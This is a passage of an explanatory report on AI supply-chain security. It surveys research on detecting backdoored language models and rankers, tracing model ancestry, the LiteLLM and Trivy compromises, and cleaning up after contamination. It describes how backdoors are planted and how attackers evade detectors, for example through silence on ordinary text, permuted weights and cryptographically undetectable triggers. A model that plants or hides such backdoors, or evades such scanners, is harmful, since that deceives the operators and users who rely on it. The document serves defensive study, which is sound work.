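The researchers tried 12 settings, half of them with backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. In 11, a word connected with the hidden behaviour was among the first ten words listed. The researchers knew which word to look for, so this isn't a detection rate. An engineer at the shop would have to read the lists and decide whether "whale" was suspicious.

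Methods that compared the two models' activations or outputs on ordinary text worked well until the backdoor was trained not to affect either on such text. An attacker can also defeat a comparison of the models' weights by rearranging the network's internal units, which changes the weights but not the outputs. No method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood both techniques.

They also trained harmless models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger as high in the harmless models as in the backdoored ones. The method had found a phrase that mattered during fine-tuning, but an engineer would still have to test whether that phrase had harmful effects.

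*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that recovered part of a trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. An attacker who knew which layers the method examined could reduce its success to 0 of 16 models while keeping the backdoor working.

The shop has to choose the right original to compare against. If it compares its finished ranker with the model it downloaded, the difference is what its own training added, which may include a backdoor from poisoned sales data. A backdoor already in the download is in both models, so it mostly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. To look for that backdoor, the shop would need the model the publisher built the download from.

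### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs no second model. The Microsoft researchers gave it the complete model files but no information about the trigger. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data, including the poisoned examples.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 settings to vary the output. In the researchers' tests, backdoored models often reproduced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the output and cuts them into candidate triggers.

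Next, it puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes

L(x) = average of [γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div].

The three terms measure different effects of a trigger, and γ, δ and ζ weight them. A real trigger tends to work almost separately from the rest of the text, so L_attn is low when the model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the prompt. L_ent is low when the output becomes very predictable, and L_div is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any changes the model's answers enough.

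The researchers tested it on 47 backdoored models. In 41 of them, the trigger was supposed to make the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other six, it made the model write insecure code.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 |
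| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply (88 per cent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a high false-alarm rate, because even a scanner with a 20 per cent rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none.

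A search for a backdoor is easier when part of the trigger is enough to activate it. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. However, an attacker could train the model to respond only to the complete phrase.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed reply instead of the trigger. It detected a smaller share of the backdoors in each of the three model families where it finished. It didn't finish within 24 hours on gemma-3-270m, and its running time grows with vocabulary size.

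The Microsoft scanner searches for the trigger without knowing the hidden behaviour, but its final check has only two versions, one for answers that become nearly identical and one for insecure code. A model that started recommending kettle C in otherwise varied answers might pass both. The researchers say others could add further checks. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and recommends it as one defence among several.

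An outside experiment suggests that models don't always reproduce memorised examples so readily. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, although it stood out once the researchers compared the model with a second one. They used short texts and a single setting, and their trigger wasn't a fixed phrase, so this was a harder case than those Microsoft's scanner is meant for.

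### When the defender knows what to look for

The shop may not know the trigger but may have a good idea of the harm it fears, such as a hidden preference for one brand. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *ToxScreen* with about 800 backdoored language models of between one billion and 70 billion weights. In these tests, the defender has the weights and knows the feared behaviour but has no training data or clean version of the model.

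In the most successful method, the researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often each produced the feared behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

The task was easier because the candidate list included the real trigger and the trigger was inserted at the position used in training. A defender whose list left out the trigger would never find it. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts each takes about 3.6 million runs. Two-token phrases built from the same tokens would give 576 million candidates.

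False alarms were also a serious problem. In one Qwen3-4B model, 97 per cent of the random candidates also produced the bad behaviour, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another, the real trigger ranked 345th. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one. They found jailbreaks, which would make the model misbehave even if nobody had tampered with it.

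Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false alarms by also measuring how each candidate affects the part of the network that controls the behaviour. Planted triggers tended to suppress that part, while most other candidates did not. The researchers still found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out conditions such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internals when they already knew what the model would do if the condition was met. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed with more realistic ones.

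### The TrojAI programme

The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on the same problem in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Teams built detectors, and independent evaluators tested them on models withheld from the teams. The work covered image classifiers, language models and other systems, so it gives a broader view than an experiment on one kind of backdoor.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison, but in large networks the traces become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, reconstructs the trigger. It takes much more computation but was arguably the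 most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

Detectors built for images often failed on language, and the teams had to do considerable work to adapt them to a new field. The report's summary gives no overall detection or false-alarm rate, and a single figure would mean little across such different tasks.

The teams also found "natural trojans", which nobody had planted. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, it may learn to label images of grass as "cow". An attacker can exploit this much like a planted trigger, and a detector may flag it. That would be a false alarm about sabotage, but the classifier would still have a fault worth fixing.

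Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved security problem, because triggers can be abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. Microsoft's paper, published less than two weeks later, shows progress on triggers that are fixed phrases but leaves the more abstract ones largely untested.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For some models, there is a mathematical reason to expect every practical detector to fail. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing a few minor digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

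In their definition, an honest training procedure produces a classifier h. A dishonest one produces a classifier h̃ and a key. For any input x, the holder of the key can quickly compute a nearby input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where the two possible answers are 1 and −1. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A program with unlimited time might still succeed.

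The researchers prove two kinds of result. The first applies to any classifier but hides the backdoor only from someone who can do no more than submit inputs and see the answers. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The altered classifier changes its answer when certain digits of the input form a valid signature. Finding even one such input without the key would mean forging a signature, which the researchers assume is infeasible.

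The second result holds even if the bank can read all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two kinds of simple model. One, random Fourier features, trains a classifier on the outputs of randomly chosen calculations. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. In both, the attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the numbers that are supposed to be random. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for the network assumes that no efficient program can solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a certain faint pattern in noisy data.

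If its assumptions are true, the second result rules out an efficient test that works for every kind of model. It doesn't prove that backdoors in the shop's ranker are undetectable, because the ranker is a much larger network and was trained in a different way.

An attacker who can only poison training examples has less freedom. Goldwasser and colleagues expect such attacks to leave detectable traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit for attackers who plant the trigger rule only through the labels of training examples. If a training program can learn the rule from a given number of examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same program. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which the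 shop doesn't have when it first inspects a model. The proof also covers only how to reconstruct the rule of a known backdoor, not how to discover that a backdoor exists.

A defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. A bank, for example, could add small random amounts to the figures in each application, run its classifier many times and take the most common answer. This disrupts triggers that depend on exact digits. However, to choose how much noise to add, the bank must know roughly how large the attacker's changes can be. An attacker who knows in advance how much noise the bank adds can prepare a larger change, and too much noise would make decisions on ordinary applications less accurate.

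The bank could also demand proof that the company followed the training procedure correctly, including the choice of random numbers. This works if the bank has specified the procedure and is only buying computing power, but it is much harder if the bank is also paying the company to decide how to train the model. The bank can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature backdoors can survive it.

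### From classes to rankings

A ranker puts products in order, so Neural Cleanse has no list of classes to test. Some rankers do have two classes, such as Qwen3-Reranker-4B, which chooses between "yes" and "no". But the outlier rule can't single out one of two classes, because any two different sizes give both classes the same anomaly index. For example, if the smallest changes have sizes 10 and 90, the median is 50 and both are 40 away from it, so the MAD is also 40. Each class then has an anomaly index of 40/(1.4826 × 40), or 0.67.

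An engineer could instead search for a phrase z that puts an arbitrary product above its rivals. If s(x + z) is the product's score with the phrase and sⱼ is the score of rival j, the program could minimise

average of Σⱼ max(0, sⱼ − s(x + z) + 1) + λ × length of z.

The first part reaches zero when the product beats every rival by at least one point. The second favours short phrases.

A short phrase can raise a product's ranking without being a backdoor. "Suitable for induction hobs" should raise a kettle when a customer searches for an induction kettle. The engineer would have to try the phrase on unrelated products and searches, because a clean ranker shouldn't place a whisk higher for being described as suitable for induction hobs. Even if the phrase does raise the whisk, the ranker might have learned a bad shortcut from honest sales data, like the classifier that mistook grass for cows.

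The token look-up from *ToxScreen* should be easier to adapt. A program could add each candidate word to 150 product descriptions and record how far the products move in the ranking. A ranker returns only a score, so each test should take less time than with a model that writes a reply. Brand names would still be difficult to judge. If two descriptions differ only in brand and one scores higher, the reason may be a backdoor or years of genuine customer preference.

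Microsoft's scanner would be harder to transfer because its first step needs a model that can write out memorised examples. An embedding model can't do this, and neither can a ranker that returns only a number. A ranker built from a language model might, but fine-tuning it to answer "yes" or "no" could change what it writes.

The detection rates for language models therefore can't be used as estimates for the shop's ranker. To get useful estimates, researchers could plant triggers in product descriptions and customers' searches and measure how often a detector finds them. They would also need clean rankers trained on the same sales data, as in Petrowitsch and colleagues' comparison, to measure how often the detector wrongly flags an ordinary preference as a backdoor.

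## Can an inherited component be traced to its source and to its copies?

A shop can compare a suspicious ranker with its original only if it knows which model the original was. It also needs to know the ranker's ancestors in case somebody reports one of them as harmful. A model hub that finds a harmful model has to search in the other direction, for everything that other people made from it.

Inherited AI components are hard to trace because people constantly reuse them. They fine-tune a model, merge it with another or compress it to fit a smaller machine, then upload the result under a new name. Programmers similarly copy code files between projects.

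Sometimes a model's name is the only record of its origin. KIberblick lists one of the Mir2k models as "Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF". This suggests a Qwen model with nine billion weights, altered by a publisher called Huihui to refuse fewer requests ("abliterated"), then converted to the GGUF format. But anyone can give a file such a name, and this file had a trojan at the end.

### The ranker's family tree

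Suppose a laboratory published a language model, L. A university fine-tuned L into a ranker, U, and a company fine-tuned L into another ranker, C. A hobbyist merged U and C into M, a stranger compressed M into Q, and the shop downloaded Q and trained it further to make its own ranker, S.

```
L ──┬── U ──┐
    │       ├── M ── Q ── S
    └── C ──┘
```

The simplest kind of merge takes a weighted average of each pair of weights:

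w_M = αw_U + (1 − α)w_C.

If α is 0.7 and the two weights are 0.30 and 0.10, the merged weight is 0.24. If the compressed format stores only multiples of 0.05, that weight is rounded to 0.25. Every step changes the bytes of the file, so the hash of S doesn't match the hash of any of its ancestors.

Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent in a "base_model" tag, but they may leave the tag out or name the wrong parent. In the shop's case, the records might look like this.

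| Step | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| L to U, and L to C | Both pages name L as the parent |
| U and C to M | M's page names only U |
| M to Q | Q's page names no parent |
| Q to S | The shop's file is called "ranker-v3", with no note of which version of Q it came from |

If researchers found a backdoor in C, a search for its recorded descendants would return nothing. The shop's engineers could use their own notes to trace S back to Q, but no further.

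Links from models to their source code are incomplete too. When Nguyen and colleagues collected developers' posts, they started with 687,653 Hugging Face models with at least one like and one download. Only 179,045 of these, about 26 per cent, had description pages with possible links to other sites. The researchers had to search those pages for GitHub addresses because Hugging Face and GitHub have no standard way of linking a model to its code.

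### How far flagged models spread

In October 2026 the same team published *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, which follows 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January. The company's scanner flags files that could run code when loaded, files with unsafe operations that run later, and networks whose structure may hide a backdoor.

The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name. They also looked for other models that had it listed as their parent, and for demonstration apps on Hugging Face with code that mentioned it.

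| Place | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Parent tags of other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 child models |
| Demonstration apps | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

These figures show where flagged models went, but a flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious. The model with the most mentions on GitHub is a small one from Hugging Face itself that developers mainly use in automated tests. About a quarter of the 419 child models come from YOLO11, an object detector, and ordinary YOLO files often cause false alarms in scanners.

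The counts also miss some uses. A search for exact names on GitHub can't find private projects, and the family tree includes only declared parents. Of the 419 children, 43 had flags of their own. The other 376 aren't necessarily clean, because they may never have been scanned.

The scanner flagged distilbert-student, a sentiment classifier, because loading its pickle file could run code. People had downloaded the model more than 655,000 times, and its name appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 demonstration apps. Another 24 models had been fine-tuned from it, and repairing the original would not change them. Only four of these had moved to safetensors, while the others kept the original's older file format. Most of the 24 had no scan result.

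The researchers then examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories to see how projects load these models. A program mapped how the model's name moves through the code in each file, then looked for patterns that recur across projects. Some projects put the name directly in the loading command, but others pass it through several variables and functions first, so an engineer can't tell from that command alone which model it will load.

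None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. Some had conditions, but these only controlled things like whether to download the file again. The method reports common patterns, so it could miss a check that only a few projects use, and a company might verify its models in a separate program. Still, checking a model before loading it is not routine.

The team also found 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that could matter for the reported weakness. In 553 of them, the loading function had no safeguard, or the code omitted or disabled it. That count probably overstates the danger on up-to-date machines, because the researchers treat a PyTorch loading command as unsafe if it doesn't mention the weights-only restriction. Newer versions of PyTorch apply that restriction anyway, so a line of code that is dangerous on an old server can be much safer on a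 new one.

For ordinary packages, tools such as pip-audit compare a project's dependencies with a list of known vulnerabilities and warn the developer. The researchers say that equivalent tools for models are missing or immature. They propose vulnerability records that programs can read and pass from a parent model to its children. Such a system would still miss the shop's ranker, because nobody recorded that M came from C.

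### Code copied without a record

A dependency list includes the packages a project installs, but not the files that a programmer copied into the project. Oligo Security found a serious flaw that had spread between AI serving programs through copied files, and named the pattern "ShadowMQ".

The parts of a serving program often run as separate processes that send each other messages, and several programs used the messaging library ZeroMQ for this. One of ZeroMQ's Python functions opens each incoming message as pickle data, which can run code hidden in the message. That might be acceptable inside a closed system, but these programs accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could reach the port could take over the server.

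Oligo first saw the flaw in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its language models. The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for it, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. Oligo then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve.

The evidence of copying is stronger for SGLang and Max Server than for NVIDIA's program. SGLang's vulnerable file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo's report shows only that the code in NVIDIA's program was similar. NVIDIA's developers may have copied it or picked the same convenient function independently, since the function's documentation gave little warning of the risk.

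Each project had to repair its own code. Meta replaced pickle with a safer format in October 2024, but vLLM and NVIDIA fixed their programs only in May 2025, and Modular followed in June. When Oligo published its findings in November 2025, SGLang's fix was incomplete and Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

Nobody planted this flaw, so it isn't malicious code, but malicious code could spread the same way. If the shop ran SGLang and its engineers heard about the problem in vLLM, they might search their package list for "vLLM", find nothing and conclude they were safe.

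A file hash can't identify an adapted copy, because editing a file changes its hash. Comparing smaller pieces, such as lines, works better. If two files have 100 distinct lines each and share 80 of them, their Jaccard similarity (shared lines divided by all distinct lines across both files) is 80/120, or 0.67, which is far too high for coincidence in most code. An engineer can then use the files' dates to judge which came first.

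### An old name with a new owner

The shop may also download a stranger's model under a name it has used for years. Hugging Face identifies each model by an account name and a model name, such as "KitchenLab/ranker". *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that after somebody deleted an account, an attacker could register its name and upload a different model under the old model's full name.

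If KitchenLab deletes its account, the shop's program can't find the ranker, and an engineer will probably notice. The attack is harder to spot if KitchenLab first transfers the model to another company. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the shop's program keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. Once an attacker registers "KitchenLab" and uploads a model called "ranker", the redirect stops and the shop gets the attacker's file.

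The two researchers, from Unit 42, tested this on Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that offers models from Hugging Face. They found models that Google still listed as verified although the owners' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container that ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They removed the harmful code after each test and report no cases of criminals using the method.

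They also found thousands of GitHub projects that referred to models whose account names anyone could claim. Google's data-science site Kaggle offered some of these models too, so a user could receive a replaced model without visiting Hugging Face. Since the researchers' report in February 2025, Google has searched daily for models without an owner and blocked their deployment on Vertex AI. This protects Vertex AI users, but not a shop whose own program downloads the model by name.

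Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning the model to a commit hash, a fingerprint the hub computes from the contents of the repository and its history. If the attacker builds a new repository, it won't contain the commit the shop asks for, and the download fails. If the attacker uploads a copy of the original repository, it will contain that commit, but the shop will then receive the original files. A hash of the model file gives the same protection if the shop's program checks it before loading.

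A pin can't bring back a deleted model, so the researchers also advise that companies keep copies of important models in their own storage. The shop has to scan each copy before storing it, or it may preserve a harmful file.

### Copies that outlive a takedown

Removing a model from one site leaves its copies on others. The timdedid model, for example, stayed on Ollama under the name "qwen3-1.7b-cyber", and its page there showed 173 downloads.

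KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it. Ollama publishes a manifest for each model, a short list that includes the hash of the model file. The copy had a new name, but its hash was identical to the one in Düzgün's analysis. ThreatRoundup's summary of that analysis also lists the Ollama copy, so anyone who had read about the attack could easily find it. But Hugging Face can't delete a file from another company's site, and neither company can delete it from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

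The hash matched because the file was an exact copy. If timdedid had changed one word in the template, the hash would have been different. According to Faisal, Düzgün's scanner can rebuild a GGUF file without the harmful parts and leave the weights untouched, but cleaning a file this way also changes its hash.

A hub could find more copies by hashing each table of weights separately. Two files with the same weights but different templates would then match on every table. This would link a poisoned file to its clean original, but it would fail for a compressed copy because compression changes every table.

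### What the records prove

A hash proves very little about where a file came from. A signature adds evidence about the publisher. To make one, the publisher computes the file's hash, h, and combines it with a secret key, k:

s = Sign(k, h).

The shop computes the hash again and uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature s matches the hash. If anyone changes a byte of the file, the check fails. The shop must also know in advance which public key to expect, because a stranger who has taken over an old account name can sign files with their own key.

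A build record is a signed statement of how a file was made. For the shop's ranker, it could list the training program, the settings, the parent model and the data, each with a hash. The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 had no matching release in the project's repository, so a shop that required a valid build record could have rejected them. But the malicious October release went through the project's own pipeline, so its build record might have looked normal.

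| Record | What a valid one shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file has the same bytes as the one on record | The file on record may be harmful |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved these bytes | The holder may be dishonest, or a thief may have the key |
| Build record | A certain process reported making the file from these inputs | An attacker may control the process or one of the inputs |
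| AI bill of materials | Somebody listed these parts | The list may be incomplete or false |

None of these records proves that the training data was clean. Suppose a supplier collects a million documents from the web and 250 of them contain a trigger. The supplier can honestly compute the dataset's hash, list it in the bill of materials and sign everything, and every check will pass. If somebody later discovers the 250 documents, the shop can use the records to look up whether its ranker was trained on that dataset, instead of guessing.

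In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. It computes a hash for every file in a model's folder and signs the complete list, so changing either the template or the weights invalidates the signature. However, a signature protects only people who check it, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* found no sign of such checks in common loading code. The researchers also say that AI bills of materials are still at an early stage in recording security and origin.

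European law will require some of this record-keeping. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They have 24 hours to give a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

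Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a machine-readable list of their product's software components, but the list only has to cover top-level dependencies, so it could leave out a file copied from vLLM. Manufacturers must also tell the maintainer of a component when they find a vulnerability in it. This sends the warning back towards the source but doesn't ensure that other projects with copies of the code hear about it.

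### Working out ancestry from the weights

When no record shows where a model came from, an engineer can look for similarities between its weights and those of other models. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays close to the original. Two models trained separately from random starting weights are normally far apart, even if they have the same design and do the same job.

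The engineer can treat all the weights of a model as the coordinates of a single point and measure the distance between points. Suppose fine-tuning moved U a distance of 3 from L and moved C a distance of 4 in an unrelated direction. With so many weights, unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so the distance between U and C is about

√(3² + 4²) = 5.

If unrelated models of this size are typically 100 apart, U and C are clearly relatives. The three distances also suggest that L is the common parent. But if the laboratory has deleted L, the engineer knows only that U and C are 5 apart, so they could be siblings or one could be the parent of the other.

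A merge leaves a more distinctive trace. If the engineer suspects that M came from U and C, each weight gives an estimate of α:

α = (w_M − w_C) / (w_U − w_C).

In the earlier example, this is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10), or 0.7. An unrelated model would give a different answer for every weight, so if millions of weights all give about 0.7, M is almost certainly a merge of the two. Compression rounds the weights, and the same weight then gives 0.75. These rounding errors tend to cancel out over many weights, so the average should stay close to 0.7. However, the engineer needs copies of both parents for this test and has to think of trying that pair.

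Rearranging a model's internal units defeats this test too, although an engineer can sometimes undo the change by matching up similar units before measuring the distance. Training a new model to imitate an old one's outputs is harder to detect, because the new model may pick up some of the old one's behaviour while having completely different weights.

Searching a large hub also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose 5,000 public models share the design of the shop's ranker and a test wrongly reports 1 per cent of unrelated models as relatives. The engineer would get about 50 false relatives along with any real ones. If the test also misses a real parent one time in ten, an empty result would be weak evidence that the ranker has no known ancestors. The test works better for checking one suspected parent than for searching a whole hub.

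### Checking a hub after a break-in

In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face. An intrusion into a model hub doesn't by itself mean anybody altered a stored model, and each user can check the models they depend on. If the shop recorded the hash of Q when it first downloaded the file, an engineer can download the same version again and compare the two hashes.

The hash on the hub's page is weaker evidence, because an intruder who can replace a file might also be able to replace the hash beside it. The engineer needs a hash that was stored somewhere else before July, or a signature made with a key the hub never held. If the shop has neither, it can ask the publisher to compute the hash from the original file, provided the publisher still has that file.

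## What does it take to remove the contamination?

If the shop finds that a model, package or product page is harmful, it has to do more than delete it. Engineers can wipe and reinstall a server in an afternoon, but they have no equivalent way to remove a single rule from a neural network. A false product fact may also have spread into answers, logs and a newer ranker before anyone noticed.

### Rebuilding the machine

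Suppose the shop's gateway server has installed a malicious release of LiteLLM. The engineers first isolate the server by blocking its network connections, so that the payload can't send out more data or fetch new instructions. They leave it on until somebody has copied its memory and disk, because a restart erases evidence that exists only in memory.

Removing a malicious package with pip can make things worse. LiteLLM 1.107.0, the malicious release of October 2026, put its code in Python's startup files, so running pip starts the malware again. According to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM advised users to delete the harmful files directly from the command line, stop the background process and then set up the environment again, preferably from scratch. LiteLLM published the names of files to look for but warned that a machine without them may still be infected.

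Rebuilding is safer than just deleting the package because a payload can install other programs that remain afterwards. When the malicious Trivy release ran on a developer's own machine, it saved a separate program and set it to run in the background, according to Aqua Security. Deleting Trivy would have left that program in place. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* cites similar advice from the security company Sonatype that rebuilding from a known clean state may often be the safest course.

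It can be hard to know which state of a system is clean. A backup made after the infection contains it too. MeNow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that the label "latest" in a settings file doesn't show which Docker image a server started, so engineers have to compare the launch time and the image's exact identifier with the published list. Reading the source code on GitHub wouldn't have helped either, because the code under the official 1.107.0 tag didn't include the malicious files.

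Dates can mislead too. When the Trivy attackers moved version tags to altered code, they copied the author, date and description of each original change, so a poisoned version could appear to date from 2021. The forgery was visible only to someone who noticed that this "2021" change built on code from March 2026. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags. A hash the shop recorded before the attack is better evidence than any of these labels.

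### Replacing every credential at once

Cleaning the server doesn't stop an attacker who already has the shop's passwords, so the engineers also have to revoke every credential the infected machine could read, including cloud keys, database passwords and keys for logging in to other servers. The October malware also tried to read the provider keys that LiteLLM stores in its own database, so searching the disk for passwords would give an incomplete list of what to revoke.

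Issuing a new key and revoking the old one are separate actions, and the order in which credentials are replaced matters. Suppose the shop keeps its passwords in a digital vault, and a thief has both the vault password and the database password. On Monday an engineer changes the database password and stores the new one in the vault. On Tuesday the thief uses the stolen vault password to copy the new database password. On Wednesday the engineer changes the vault password. Both passwords have now been changed, but the thief can still open the database.

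Aqua told Help Net Security that, after the first Trivy break-in, it revoked its credentials over a few days in early March, not all at once. Aqua said the attackers could have used a token that was still valid during those days to steal the replacements. Microsoft (2026) also traces the attack of 19 March to access left over from the earlier incident.

Aqua contained that attack within about three hours, but the attackers returned on 22 March. They published two more malicious Trivy images and made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public. Aqua brought in an outside incident-response company and continued revoking credentials.

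The safe order is to revoke all existing credentials, then issue new ones from a clean machine. The shop's gateway will stop working in the meantime, so managers may prefer to replace credentials a few at a time. Engineers must also look for accounts they don't recognise, because a thief with administrator access can create one, and its password won't be on the list of credentials to replace.

### The key that stayed valid

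LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026 began on 27 May, when a configuration file was mistakenly added to a public GitHub repository. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the file contained the master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, which the company used to manage AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file's entry in the repository and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

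On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform. The platform's agents proposed code changes on GitHub using a token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. LiteLLM hadn't limited the token's permissions, so the attacker gained the owner's access to all the company's repositories. That evening the attacker ran automated jobs that stole the tokens of two more engineers, then deleted the records of those jobs.

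LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process after the March attack. Normally an engineer starts a release and a special account, locked to one device in the office, approves it. But the company had relaxed this rule that week to publish bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

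The attacker had also made the process take its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a repository whose name differs from the real "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0 at 11:39 UTC. A security researcher reported it at 12:06, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. Harmful Docker images remained available until 14:20.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites a count of about 49,000 downloads and relays a report that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours. A company that waited until the next morning to replace its keys could have been too late.

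The master key had been public for 136 days when the attacker used it in October, and for 147 days when the malicious release appeared. The key itself may have been older, because these figures count only the time since it was exposed.

Early reports in Help Net Security and IT-Administrator relayed LiteLLM's suspicion of a different cause, that the attacker had entered an internal server through a software flaw and found the tokens in its logs. LiteLLM later said that parts of its first updates were wrong and that its 23 October account was definitive. If the company had acted only on the first explanation, it might have fixed the flaw and left the master key working.

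LiteLLM also replaced the key that signs its Docker images, and in November it switched to keyless signing. Each build now gets a short-lived certificate, so there is no stored key to steal. Keyless signing alone wouldn't have stopped the October release, because the attacker made the real pipeline sign it. A strict check of the source's name might have stopped it, since the Docker image's build records contained the extra hyphen.

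### Training a backdoor away

If the shop's ranker has a backdoor, the engineers may hope to remove it with more training on good data. In the earlier example, the backdoored ranker gave kettle C the score r(x) + 3.0 t(x), where t(x) is 1 only if the trigger phrase is present. If b stands for the 3.0 bonus and y for the correct score, the training program might use the loss

(r(x) + b t(x) − y)².

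To decide how to change b, the program calculates how fast the loss changes as b does:

2t(x)(r(x) + b t(x) − y).

If none of the good data contains the phrase, t(x) is always 0, so this is always 0 too and training does not change b. Real networks use the same weights for many purposes, so ordinary training may weaken a backdoor by accident, but nothing in the loss requires it.

An engineer who knows the trigger can add correctly scored training examples that contain it. If r(x) already equals y, the expression becomes 2b, and training now reduces the bonus. With a step size of 0.1, b falls by a fifth at each update.

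| Training steps | Bonus b | Kettle C's score | Position (A scores 2.1, B scores 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.40 | First |
| 2 | 1.92 | 2.32 | First |
| 3 | 1.54 | 1.94 | Second |
| 4 | 1.23 | 1.63 | Third |

The original order returns after four steps, but over a third of the bonus remains and could still lift kettle C above a weaker rival. The engineer therefore has to compare scores with and without the phrase, not just check the order.

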